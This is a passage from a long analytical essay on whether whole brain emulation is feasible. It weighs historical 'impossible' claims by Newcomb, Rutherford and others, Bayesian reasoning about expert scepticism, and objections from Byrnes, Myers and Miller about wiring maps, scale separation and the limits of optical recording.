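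Eon's next target is less plausible. According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, the company wants to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, or by early 2028. E11 Bio's own optimistic plan is to finish mapping a mouse brain by the end of 2029. Eon would repeat the Human Brain Project's mistake if it built the model before anyone had mapped the wiring.

### A barrier, missing data or poor design?

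If a model failed despite having all the relevant measurements, that would be evidence of a barrier in principle. No project has come close to having all those measurements. The model that Randi and colleagues fitted to their own data did fail. Experiments with mutant worms showed that this was partly because the model left out a signal that researchers can detect and measure, though it may also have left out many other parts of the worm's biology.

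The Human Brain Project failed mainly because its leaders committed to simulating the human brain by a fixed date before they knew which details a model needed or had any way to collect them. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that researchers first gather wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, then find out which details matter, and only then build models of mammals.

Missing data is a good explanation for the first 30 years of work on the worm, but a weaker one for the last ten, since researchers have had good calcium sensors and fast microscopes for most of that time. Advocates can fairly answer that few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and Dalrymple's forecast failed partly because he stopped working on the project after about a year.

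But missing data can excuse any failure unless someone specifies how much data would be enough. The Asterisk essay comes close, claiming that today's tools can produce an accurate worm simulation given recordings from thousands of worms. It proposes testing whether the virtual worm responds to a poke or a flash of light as a real one would, without drifting further from reality over time. If a well-funded team collected those recordings and its worm still failed the test, optimists would need a different explanation.

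## When should a claim that something cannot be done be believed?

Famous mistakes by eminent scientists are weak evidence that today's sceptics are wrong, because people rarely remember the sceptics who were right. The reason a sceptic gives is a better guide. An objection based on a physical law or a calculated limit can rule out the designs it covers, but complexity alone is very little reason to think something impossible. Two of the most quoted mistakes, Simon Newcomb's about aeroplanes and Ernest Rutherford's about atomic power, began with largely sound arguments about particular designs, which both men wrongly extended to every design.

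### Clarke's case against expert pessimism

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the best-known case against pessimistic experts in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, which *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) excerpts at length. Clarke divided experts' mistaken claims that something is impossible into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

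One of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve is a 1926 argument by Professor A. W. Bickerton that nobody could shoot a projectile to the Moon. Bickerton calculated that each gram would need 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, whereas a gram of nitroglycerine supplies less than 1,500. But the fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket can burn it near the ground and give the energy to a much smaller payload. Kerosene and liquid oxygen also hold more energy than nitroglycerine, as rocket pioneers had already explained. A Soviet probe hit the Moon in 1959.

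Clarke's main example of a failure of imagination was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. By the 1860s astronomers were learning this with the spectroscope, which splits starlight into colours that reveal the chemical elements present. Clarke did not blame Comte for failing to foresee this instrument, since nobody could have.

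From such cases Clarke drew his first law. When a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, the scientist is almost certainly right. When the scientist says that something is impossible, he or she is very probably wrong. (In physics, Clarke joked, "elderly" means over thirty.)

Even if the law is true, it does not help forecast a date. Clarke said he was concerned only with what people could achieve, and that whether it took ten years or ten thousand made no difference to his argument. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) includes Clarke's account of Charles Babbage, who had worked out the principles of an automatic computer by 1819. The British government gave Babbage £17,000, but he never finished his machine because nobody could make its parts precisely enough. Clarke concluded that Babbage was born a hundred years too soon.

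Clarke also claimed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". No failure could refute this, because a believer can always reply that people didn't want the technology enough.

### What Newcomb claimed about flight

Newcomb, a celebrated American astronomer, published his article on flying machines on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. He included an essay with the same title in his 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. Publishing it after the Wrights had flown looks worse now than it did then, because many people doubted the brothers' claims until they flew in public in 1908. A 1904 survey of aeronautics in The Popular Science Monthly also missed the significance of their flight.

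Newcomb claimed only that no machine built from "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. A material a hundred times as strong as steel, or some way of reversing gravity, might change that. In the 1903 article he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would discover forces that let people fly between continents, but the book says only that this is "not impossible".

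Newcomb was broadly correct about how a wing works: a slightly tilted surface can support any weight if it moves through the air fast enough. His main objection concerned size. If a designer enlarges a flying machine without changing its shape, its weight grows as the cube of its length but its wing area grows only as the square, so the weight on each square foot of wing grows in proportion to the length. Newcomb thought an inventor might build a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch case, but he doubted that any machine big enough for a person would get off the ground.

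This law holds, but only for machines of the same shape. Alexander Graham Bell had already pointed out that engineers could avoid it by changing the design as the machine grew, in effect combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and limited his law accordingly. He then asked how anyone would combine the forces of the small machines, and ended the essay with a conclusion about all known machinery.

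Newcomb also worried about landing. He imagined a wing ten feet square, which would have to travel at a few hundred feet per second to support a man, so a pilot who slowed down to land would fall. The Wrights' aeroplane had about 510 square feet of wing, five times as much, so it could fly at roughly 50 feet per second and land on skids. It also had a petrol engine, while the only engines Newcomb discussed ran on steam or electricity.

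Newcomb explained lift well, so Clarke was too harsh when he wrote that Newcomb didn't understand the basic principles of aerodynamics. Newcomb's more serious mistake was to present the difficulties of the designs he had considered as proof that no design could work.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. Physicists had recently begun splitting light nuclei by firing protons at them with a machine that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built at Rutherford's laboratory. According to the next day's report in The Times, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford said that a single reaction could release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that the process would not produce energy on average. He called it "a very poor and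 inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who hoped to get useful power by transforming atoms "was talking moonshine".

A rough calculation supports Rutherford's claim that proton beams were a poor way to produce energy. When one of Cockcroft and Walton's fastest protons splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 25 times the proton's energy. To break even, at least one proton in 25 would have to cause a reaction, but fewer than one in a million does, because nearly all of them lose their energy to electrons in the target. The method therefore fell short by a factor of at least 40,000, and small improvements to the machine could not have closed that gap.

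Newspapers and journals mostly passed on the conclusion without the reasoning. Nature's report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), gave one sentence to the claim that atomic power was the "merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) said experiments had proved hopes of atomic power to be moonshine. Yet Nature's report also predicted that the neutron, discovered the year before, would be a "very powerful weapon of research". Neutrons later made atomic power possible because they have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons.

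Rutherford may not have meant his remark as a general forecast. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played this down because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that he feared people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. But he had already expressed doubts in a 1923 newspaper interview, *The Power of the Atom*, nine years before the discovery of the neutron, so at least some of his scepticism was probably sincere. If Jenkin is right about the later remarks, though, they are poor evidence of what Rutherford expected.

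### Szilard's reply

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read an account of the speech. He objected, according to the New York Review of Books, that even Rutherford couldn't know what somebody else might invent. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, describes Szilard crossing a London street on 12 September 1933 as he saw how atoms might supply power. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two neutrons, each of those could trigger another reaction, and the process would sustain itself without a beam to keep supplying energy.

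When Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, he didn't know of any element that behaved this way. According to his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he looked for suitable elements and became particularly interested in indium, until his experiments showed that neutrons weren't splitting it. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent, because he couldn't make the process work.

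Within weeks Szilard learned that Otto Hahn's experiments in Germany had shown that neutrons split uranium. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn used a rented gram of radium to show, in one afternoon, that splitting uranium releases more neutrons. The first self-sustaining chain reaction followed in Chicago in 1942.

Szilard was right that Rutherford couldn't rule out an unknown reaction. But he gave no reason to expect one by a particular date, and he himself gave up the search after five years. Until physicists discovered that uranium splits, a sceptic could truthfully say that nobody knew how to get useful energy from atoms.

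### Why famous mistakes prove little

People collect these quotations because the speakers were wrong. Evans points out in *Not even wrong* that people dismissed aircraft, cars, telephones and personal computers as toys. To judge how reliable such dismissals are, we would also need to know how many other inventions dismissed as toys never became anything more.

Newcomb's essay contains a refusal that has held up much better than his verdict on aeroplanes. Inventors had suggested making a balloon by pumping all the air out of a thin, hollow container, and Newcomb called the idea futile because no known substance could withstand the pressure. Suppose the container is a sphere of radius R with a wall of thickness t. To float in air, a steel sphere must have a t of less than about R/19,000. The outside pressure P at which even a perfect thin sphere buckles is approximately

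P = 1.2 · E · (t/R)²

where E measures the stiffness of the material. For steel this comes to less than 1% of normal air pressure, and even a diamond sphere would buckle at about a fifth of it. The calculation doesn't cover a braced or layered wall, so somebody may yet find a way round it. But nobody has flown such a balloon, and nobody quotes Newcomb on the subject.

Perpetual motion is a more important example. In 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines. Decades later, physicists established the conservation of energy, which explains why a machine can't do work forever without a source of energy. Inventors have continued to propose such machines, and none has worked. The academy's decision saved its members a great deal of time, but it isn't an interesting story to tell.

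Optimists have also made predictions that failed. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. More than 70 years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. Bhabha may still have been right that fusion power is possible, since fusion powers the Sun and so breaks no physical law. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers delivered to it, but the lasers used roughly a hundred times as much electricity as the fusion produced. Rutherford had described the same kind of overall loss for proton beams.

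Arguments from past success have a similar weakness. In 1936 the astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed a book about rockets whose author reminded readers that people had once thought aeroplanes impossible. Woolley replied that "an analogy such as this may be misleading". He was wrong about rockets but right about the analogy, because the success of aeroplanes did not show that rockets would work. Newcomb had made the same point about people who expected flight because engineers had already built the telegraph.

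### How often do technology forecasts come true?

A fairer test would start with forecasts written down before the outcomes were known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright judged fewer than half of these forecasts both good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields.

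In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues compared technology forecasts made by different methods. Quantitative methods, such as extending trends, gave the most accurate dates. Forecasts from experts were the most likely to describe something that eventually happened, even if the date was wrong. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasters were about as likely to name a date too late as too early.

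These results partly support the optimistic half of Clarke's law, because experts seem better at judging whether something will happen than when. Albright's results also suggest treating the parts of brain emulation separately, since forecasts about computing have been more accurate than forecasts about biology.

Neither study tests the pessimistic half of the law, because both scored predictions that something would happen. To test claims of impossibility the same way, someone would have to collect everything experts had called impossible by some date and count how much of it has since been achieved.

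As a crude substitute, Clarke's book lists 16 things that people had imagined for centuries, only some of which existed when he wrote. They include cars, submarines, spaceships and telephones, but also immortality, teleportation, telepathy and communication with the dead. Someone who had said "never" to all 16 would have been right about roughly half so far. Clarke meant the list to be provocative, so this isn't a real success rate for sceptics, but it shows how different the record looks when the list includes things nobody has achieved.

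### How much is an expert's "impossible" worth?

Experts often express doubt without stating the probability they have in mind. Szilard recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi said "Nuts!" when he heard Szilard's idea about uranium in 1939. When pressed, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, which he put at 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means people may die.

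Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an expert's claim that a technology is impossible should lower the estimated probability that it will work. Suppose, for illustration, that experts assess 1,000 proposed technologies, of which 100 will eventually work, and that they call 60% of the 900 failures and 20% of the 100 successes impossible. Their claims of impossibility would be right 540 times and wrong 20 times. A technology they call impossible would therefore have a 20 in 560 chance of working, or 3.6%, compared with 10% before they gave their judgment. Someone who read only about the 20 mistakes would not learn of the 540 correct judgments.

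The general rule is

odds of success after the refusal = odds before × (s/f)

where s is the share of successful technologies that experts call impossible and f is the share of failures that they call impossible. In the example, the odds before are 1 to 9 and s/f is one third, so the odds afterwards are 1 to 27.

| Failures called impossible (f) | Successes called impossible (s) | Chance of success, starting from 10% | Chance of success, starting from 50% |
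|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

In the top row, experts call technologies that work "impossible" as often as technologies that don't, so their saying it is no evidence either way, however confident they sound. It is evidence that a technology will fail only to the extent that experts say "impossible" more often of technologies that fail.

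The rule also shows how strong a claim Clarke's first law makes. If an idea starts with a 10% chance of success, an expert's rejection is more likely to be wrong than right only if s is more than nine times f, meaning that experts reject good ideas at over nine times the rate of bad ones. Even if the idea starts at 50%, experts would have to reject good ideas at a higher rate than bad ones. In either case, a rejection would make success more likely. Clarke's collection of mistakes can't establish that experts are this unreliable, because it contains no information about f.

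If ten experts, each with the record in the middle row, independently concluded that something could not be done, their agreement would be overwhelming evidence. But ten experts repeating the same argument provide little more evidence than one.

### Which reasons for disbelief are strongest?

Nobody has measured s and f for different kinds of objection, so the ranking below is an inference from the cases. It runs from the strongest grounds for disbelief to the weakest.

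| What the objection cites | Example | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A physical law or a calculated limit | Perpetual motion; power from proton beams | A mistake in the calculation, or a design it doesn't cover |
| A necessary step with no known method | Comte on the stars | A discovery that supplies the method |
| Today's cost or speed, multiplied by the size of the job | Baltimore's 100 years for the human genome | A cheaper method or a bigger budget |
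| Complexity alone | Levinthal's count of protein shapes, if used to call prediction hopeless | Any shortcut |

A law or calculated limit is the strongest ground for claiming that something cannot be done, partly because other people can check it. Bickerton was wrong, but critics could see exactly where because he had given numbers. Such an objection deserves great weight once competent opponents have tried and failed to find a mistake in it. Even then, it applies only to designs that share its assumptions.

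If nobody knows how to do something, that is good evidence that it won't be done soon, but poor evidence that it will never be done. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led the American scientific war effort, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years" because nobody knew how to build one. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile less than 12 years later. Whether that makes Bush wrong depends on what he meant by "many". Comte's claim that we would never learn the chemical composition of the stars was much less defensible than a claim that no astronomer of his time had a method for doing so.

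Scaling up today's costs shows how expensive a project would be if nothing changed. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated correctly that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel, and he let his listeners conclude that it would be impractical. In Clarke's account, carrying a five-ton atomic bomb between continents would have taken a rocket of about 200 tons, some 14 times as heavy as the German V-2. American planners largely abandoned the idea for several years, while the Soviet Union built the rocket. Cherwell's calculation correctly implied that such a rocket would be large and expensive, but it didn't show that no government would pay for one.

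Complexity alone is the weakest reason to believe that something cannot be done, because it doesn't show that any particular step must fail. A sceptic can strengthen the objection by explaining why the complexity matters, for example by showing that every known method requires more measurements than anyone could make. The objection should then be judged as an argument about a missing method or a calculated limit.

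Many disputes about feasibility are about performance. Hein, a systems engineer at Université Paris-Saclay, reconstructed the debates over four technologies and found that in all four, people doubted that the technology would perform well enough. Only for the more speculative technologies did they also doubt the underlying physical effects or working principles. A sceptic may therefore accept that a machine could work in some form and still have good reason to doubt that it will do what its advocates promise.

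### What advocates owe in return

If sceptics have to say which step will fail, advocates should have to explain how to test whether it will. The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed a standard for doing this in *Falsifiable design* (Unenumerated, 2007). He thought debates about future technology mostly pitted dismissive critics against people such as Kurzweil, who predicted runaway progress, and that neither side had a disciplined way to test its claims.

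Szabo started from patent law, which requires an inventor to describe an invention in enough detail for another engineer to build it without starting a new research project. Nobody can do this for a technology that is decades away, so Szabo proposed that advocates describe the research project instead. This would be a series of experiments that would lead to a working invention if they succeeded and, if they failed, would show that the design probably can't work.

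A falsifiable design therefore includes more than a sketch of the finished machine. Its designers explain how the machine would work, list every assumption not yet tested in a laboratory, and propose experiments that would reduce the uncertainty step by step. They do not have to know how to build the machine yet. But Szabo thought that no important decision should rest on a proposal whose designers hide its uncertainties or offer no way to reduce them.

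He asked for less in fields where theory is already reliable. A mathematical proof can be enough in computer science, and known physics is enough to plan a spacecraft's path. Predictions are much less reliable when a design depends on new materials or chemical reactions. Patent law similarly requires more detail for inventions in chemistry and biology than for software or mechanical devices.

Szabo would treat a design that nobody can test as science fiction, even if the only obstacle is that the necessary instruments don't exist yet. This strict standard could exclude some ideas that later turn out to be right, but it is still reasonable for deciding what to plan around, because people can reconsider an idea if it becomes testable.

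Szilard's proposal for a chain reaction came close to meeting the standard. He specified that he needed an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs, and experimenters could test elements one at a time. His failure with indium counted against indium but not against uranium, which he hadn't tested. A good falsifiable design should therefore also state how much a failed experiment would rule out.

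For brain emulation, the untested assumptions include scale separation and that researchers can infer a neuron's activity from its structure. The Asterisk essay proposes a worm test that has roughly the right form, because it specifies the recordings a modeller would need and the behaviour the model would have to reproduce. A promise to emulate a mouse by a certain year does not have this form, because a missed date could equally be due to a barrier, a shortage of money or a slow start.

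## Which objections to brain emulation are more than incredulity?

Most serious objections to brain emulation are more than incredulity, because they are about something an emulator would need and doesn't yet have. The strongest are that a wiring map leaves out molecular details that affect behaviour, and that nobody can record every neuron in a living mammal. These are good reasons to doubt early dates for emulation, but they don't show that it will never work. The claim that brains get harder to understand the more people study them is too vague to test as it stands. The dispute over the genome has little bearing on an emulation built from a scan.

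### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an essay in MIT Technology Review disputing Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would surpass all human abilities. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out their reasoning step by step. Allen and Greaves argued that human-level software would have to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch, and they thought all three unlikely by 2045.

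Allen and Greaves's best-known argument is that scientists slow down as they go deeper into a natural system, because they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their contrast between a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, and a brain, in which evolution and the environment have refined every circuit individually. They concluded that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Kling thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics.

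AI Impacts points out that this evidence is only qualitative. Without some measure of how much neuroscientists know and how fast they are learning, a slowdown doesn't show that they will miss a particular date.

Skepticblog suggests that, for some problems, each 1% improvement might be ten times as difficult as the one before. If researchers' tools double in power every year, each further 1% then takes 3.3 years, so exponentially better tools produce only steady progress, and the whole job takes about 330 years. But if each 1% is only a tenth harder than the last, each takes 50 days and the whole job takes 14 years. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for the brain.

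Skepticblog's examples from 2010 have not held up. It said speech recognition had reached diminishing returns, but neural networks made it far more accurate over the following decade. It also said that the last 10% of the genome was as easy to decode as the first, but the last 8% took another 19 years. People are evidently not very good at predicting which problems will have diminishing returns.

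Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law. Kurzweil replied in the magazine that had published their objection, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes much of his answer. He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole is highly predictable. He added that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, researchers look harder for the next.

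The comparison with a gas is weak. A gas is predictable because it has an enormous number of molecules moving almost independently, while a field such as connectomics has a few large projects that often share funders and setbacks. His point about vacuum tubes is better, but it concerns computing power, which Allen and Greaves had not called the main problem.

Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. He wanted to study neurons and brain modules and use what he learned to build AI. He therefore accepted that understanding is necessary and disputed only how quickly it would come.

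Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning lets people model systems they don't understand, so a brake on understanding doesn't matter. This is the answer that advocates of emulation need. His evidence is thin because it comes from functional MRI, which measures blood flow in blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. But his reasoning is the same as the 2008 roadmap's, and the copied 6502 chip shows that this approach can work for a machine whose parts follow a known rule.

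Allen and Greaves partly anticipated this reply. They accepted that somebody might scan a brain well, but said a modeller would still have to know how its parts behave. Their essay, covered in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, compares the problem to simulating a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy. Emulation doesn't depend on theories of the whole brain, but it would stop if research on neurons and synapses stalled.

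### Copying without reverse-engineering

The best argument that emulating a brain takes more than knowledge of its parts comes from the researcher Steven Byrnes, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Reverse-engineering here means working out what each piece of the brain is for. Byrnes supports making a human connectome and accepts that it should come first, with or without reverse-engineering. But he doubts that anyone could then measure how each neuron responds to its inputs, connect the neurons and get a working brain.

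One of his examples is the release of breast milk. While a baby suckles, neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. The physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades trying to reproduce these pulses from the properties of individual cells, and published a working model in 2008. The neurons turned out to release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Anyone who wanted only the right output could have written a rule to release a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

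Leng's group had unusually accessible neurons and knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to explain. Byrnes argues that someone emulating a brain without understanding it would not have that knowledge for most circuits. If the model behaved wrongly, they would not know which measurement was missing. Even if it behaved roughly right, they might not know whether it was accurate enough.

Byrnes also disputes the idea that copying requires learning fewer things. Advocates tend to assume that brains arrange a small number of standard parts into a huge number of different circuits, so studying the parts would take less work than studying the circuits. He thinks the two numbers may be similar, because brains contain many odd parts. For example, the thalamus has junctions that connect three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals through its dendrites.

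The 2024 fly model is some evidence against Byrnes. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same simple rule and still predicted most of the simple responses they tested. But they already knew what the feeding circuit was for, so they knew what to test, and they explained the model's failures with biology that others had already worked out. People building an emulation can also look for mistakes before running the whole model, by comparing simulated neurons and small circuits with recordings from real ones. If those recordings exist, this would make errors easier to find than Byrnes suggests.

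Byrnes doesn't treat failure with the worm as decisive. He notes that Dalrymple, who abandoned his own worm project, remains hopeful about uploading humans. In a comment under the post, another participant in a workshop on emulation proposes avoiding the problem by filling a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, then training a neural network to behave as the mouse does. That might produce a very good imitation, but by the usual definition it would be a simulation rather than an emulation unless its internal workings also matched the mouse's.

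Byrnes's argument works well against anyone who thinks that emulation needs no understanding of brain function, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not claim this. The remaining dispute is about how much understanding emulation needs, and decades of work on one hormone's pulses suggest that it could need a lot.

### What the genome can limit

In the calculation that Myers attacked in 2010, Kurzweil started with the genome's 800 million bytes. He estimated that compression would reduce them to 50 million and assigned half of these to the brain. He then converted those 25 million bytes into a million lines of code.

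In the post that Gizmodo ran, Myers used particular proteins to show what this leaves out. One of them, RHEB, is a chain of just 184 amino acids, which he reckoned Kurzweil would reduce to about 12 bytes. But what RHEB does depends on how it interacts with other proteins in the cell, and biologists learned this from experiments, not from its sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to work out everything an unknown protein does from its sequence. He was right, although in 2020 AlphaFold largely solved the protein-folding problem, which he had called an essential first step.

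Kurzweil's defence was that the genome still limits the brain's complexity before it interacts with its environment. According to Freethought Blogs, Myers replied that the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't limit the complexity of the software that runs on it. Skepticblog added that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. For instance, the visual cortex needs visual input to develop normally, and binocular depth perception develops only if both eyes are used.

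A rough inequality makes the disagreement clearer:

I(brain) ≤ I(genome) + I(egg cell) + I(experience) + I(chance)

Here I stands for the length of the shortest full description of something, and "chance" covers random events as the brain grows. Kurzweil's limit applies only to the genome term. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion neurons each of its 100 trillion connections targets would take about 36 bits per connection, or 450 trillion bytes in total, which is 18 million times his 25 million bytes. Compression would reduce the total, because most connections are short, but there is no reason to think it would bring it close to the size of the genome.

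The same inequality reveals a gap in Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves. He called it "simply impossible" for every circuit to be unique, because the design would then need hundreds of trillions of bytes. But they had said that both evolution and the environment shaped each circuit, and the environment can supply information that isn't in the genome. Kurzweil conceded that experience adds a significant amount of information.

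Myers therefore made the stronger argument about development, and his evidence is well-established biology. But it is weak evidence against emulation, because a scan of an adult brain would capture the results of experience and chance directly.

The one legitimate use of Kurzweil's limit is to suggest that the brain can't have an unlimited number of fundamentally different rules. Byrnes uses similar reasoning to estimate that the brain has at most a few thousand functional circuits to understand, since about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to build the rest of the body as well. The same genes also have to specify all the brain's types of neuron and synapse, so if his reasoning is right, the list of strange parts that worries him must be limited too.

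### What a wiring map leaves out

In 2015 Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, wrote in The New York Times that connectomics "falls far short of the goal of reconstructing a mind" (quoted in Slashdot's *Will You Ever Be Able To Upload Your Brain?*). His reasons were that nobody was close to mapping a mammal's brain and that even a finished map would leave out much of what determines how synapses and neurons behave.

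His point about mapping is weaker now. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* quotes him saying that nobody had a realistic estimate of how long brain-sized maps would take. Wellcome published an estimate for the mouse eight years later, and MICrONS has mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

His point about missing information has become stronger, because in the Princeton experiments the worm's wiring predicted its neurons' responses poorly. Davy Deng, a doctoral student trying to build a digital worm brain, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the failure to emulate the worm shows that "a wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". He proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

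The missing information is of several kinds, and some of it would be much easier to collect than the rest.

| Missing information | Why it matters | Could a scan of dead tissue supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Determines how much one neuron affects another | Partly, since larger synapses tend to be stronger |
| Receptors and neuropeptides | Determine which chemicals affect a neuron, and how | Perhaps, with a label for each important protein |
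| Slow chemical changes inside cells | Can affect what an animal learns hours later | Only if preservation keeps them and a label reveals them |
| Rules by which synapses change | Determine how the model learns | Not directly; experimenters have to watch living cells |

Receptors are a particular problem for emulation. Some let ions into a neuron when a chemical arrives, which is easy to model. Others, called metabotropic receptors, start a chain of reactions inside the cell. Byrnes says these reactions can change almost anything about a neuron, including how it learns and which genes it uses, over almost any length of time.

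*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* considers a plan to label receptors in expanded tissue with fluorescent tags. It says the most likely way for the plan to fail is that researchers can't tell enough kinds of protein apart. They could wash out each set of tags and add another, if the tissue survives repeated washing. E11 Bio's pilot did something similar, reading 18 proteins in seven rounds. At that rate, reading 200 kinds would take 78 rounds.

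Proponents of emulation can reply that they don't need to measure everything in every neuron. If all neurons of one type have the same receptors and follow the same rules, researchers can study a few living examples and apply the results to the rest. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University who studies the worm C. elegans, rejected this idea in MIT Technology Review in 2015. He argued that the features of neurons and synapses that make somebody a particular person are not generic. If he is right, average values for each type might still be enough to emulate a generic mouse, but not a particular one.

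The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* answered Miller. The foundation, whose president is Hayworth, stresses that Miller agrees emulation is possible and consistent with current knowledge of the brain. That is a fair point, so they disagree mostly about how long emulation will take and how much detail it needs. Myers, by contrast, endorsed Miller's conclusion in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (Freethought Blogs, 2015), a title that goes well beyond what Miller's argument supports.

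### What if no level of detail is enough?

Every plan for emulation assumes scale separation, so proof that brains lack it would be the most damaging objection, as Sandberg and Bostrom accept.

The condition can be written fairly precisely. Let x be the complete physical state of a brain, down to its molecules. Let X be a coarser description, such as the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse, and let X′ be that coarser description a moment later. Scale separation holds at the level of X if

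P(X′ | x) ≈ P(X′ | X)

The formula means that someone who knows X can predict the next X about as well as someone who knows every molecule. It uses probabilities because brains are noisy. Molecular events may well change what a brain does on a particular occasion, but that isn't a problem if a model can treat them as random noise with the right statistics.

A counterexample needs two brains that match at the coarse level but behave more differently than chance would explain. One of Byrnes's cases comes close. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new later avoids that food. In 2015 the neuroscientists Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely explanation in two chemical changes inside certain neurons. Both changes begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste; one lasts about three hours and the other about eight. Two rats could therefore have the same wiring, synaptic strengths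 and electrical activity, yet learn different things from the same nausea.

This would show that a model containing only wiring, synaptic strengths and electrical activity is too coarse, but emulation might still be possible, because a modeller could add the two chemical changes as extra variables. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail, from whole modules of the mind down to quantum interactions, and a failure at one level only means that the modeller has to use a finer one. But by their estimates, following individual molecules takes 10^25 times as much computing as simulating a network of spiking neurons. In practice, then, an objector only has to show that scale separation fails at every level that computers could feasibly simulate.

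Nobody has shown that the brain lacks a scale below which an emulation could leave out the details. Sandberg and Bostrom worry that stimulating one neuron can sway an animal's decision, but that counts only against models too coarse to include single neurons. There is also reason to expect such a scale somewhere above individual molecules. Cells replace most of the proteins in a synapse within days or weeks, but memories can last for decades, so a memory can't depend on any particular molecule staying in place. It could still depend on the concentrations or arrangement of molecules, which the cell maintains while replacing individual ones.

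Experts have not agreed on where the gap might be. At the 2007 workshop, John Fiala thought capturing an individual brain would require at least spiking neurons and probably the chemistry inside them. Two participants suggested including detail down to the states and positions of protein complexes, at least for early emulations. Almost two decades later, Jeffrey Brown, who is building AI tools at MIT to map brains, told the McGovern Institute there was still no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

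### Recording a living mammal

An optical recording of a whole mouse brain would need to gather about 700 times as much data per second as today's best recordings do. The more stubborn problem is that brain tissue scatters light. In two-photon microscopy, the usual way to image neurons below the surface, the signal at depth d falls roughly as

e^(−2d/L)

where L is the distance over which most of the light scatters. For the infrared light that microscopists use, L is typically around 0.2 millimetres. One millimetre down, the signal is therefore about 22,000 times weaker than at the surface, and a mouse's brain is several millimetres deep. Microscopists can use a more powerful laser, but only until it overheats the tissue.

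This limit is calculated, so it should be taken more seriously than a complaint that brains are complicated. It applies only to light that has to pass through intact tissue from outside. Longer wavelengths go somewhat deeper, and surgeons can insert lenses, light sources or electrodes, but these implants all displace or damage tissue. Nobody has a credible method for recording every neuron in a living mouse.

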